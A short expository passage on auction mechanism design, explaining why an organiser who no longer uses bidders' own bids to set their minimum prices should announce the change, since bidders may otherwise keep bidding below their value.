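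An organiser who has stopped using people's own bids to set their minimum prices should tell them so, because they cannot see this from their results. A bidder whose minimum price rises after she bids high may reasonably suspect that her own bid caused it, even if the increase came entirely from other people's bids. Unless she believes the organiser, she may keep bidding below her value to hold down her future minimum prices, even though her bids no longer affect them.
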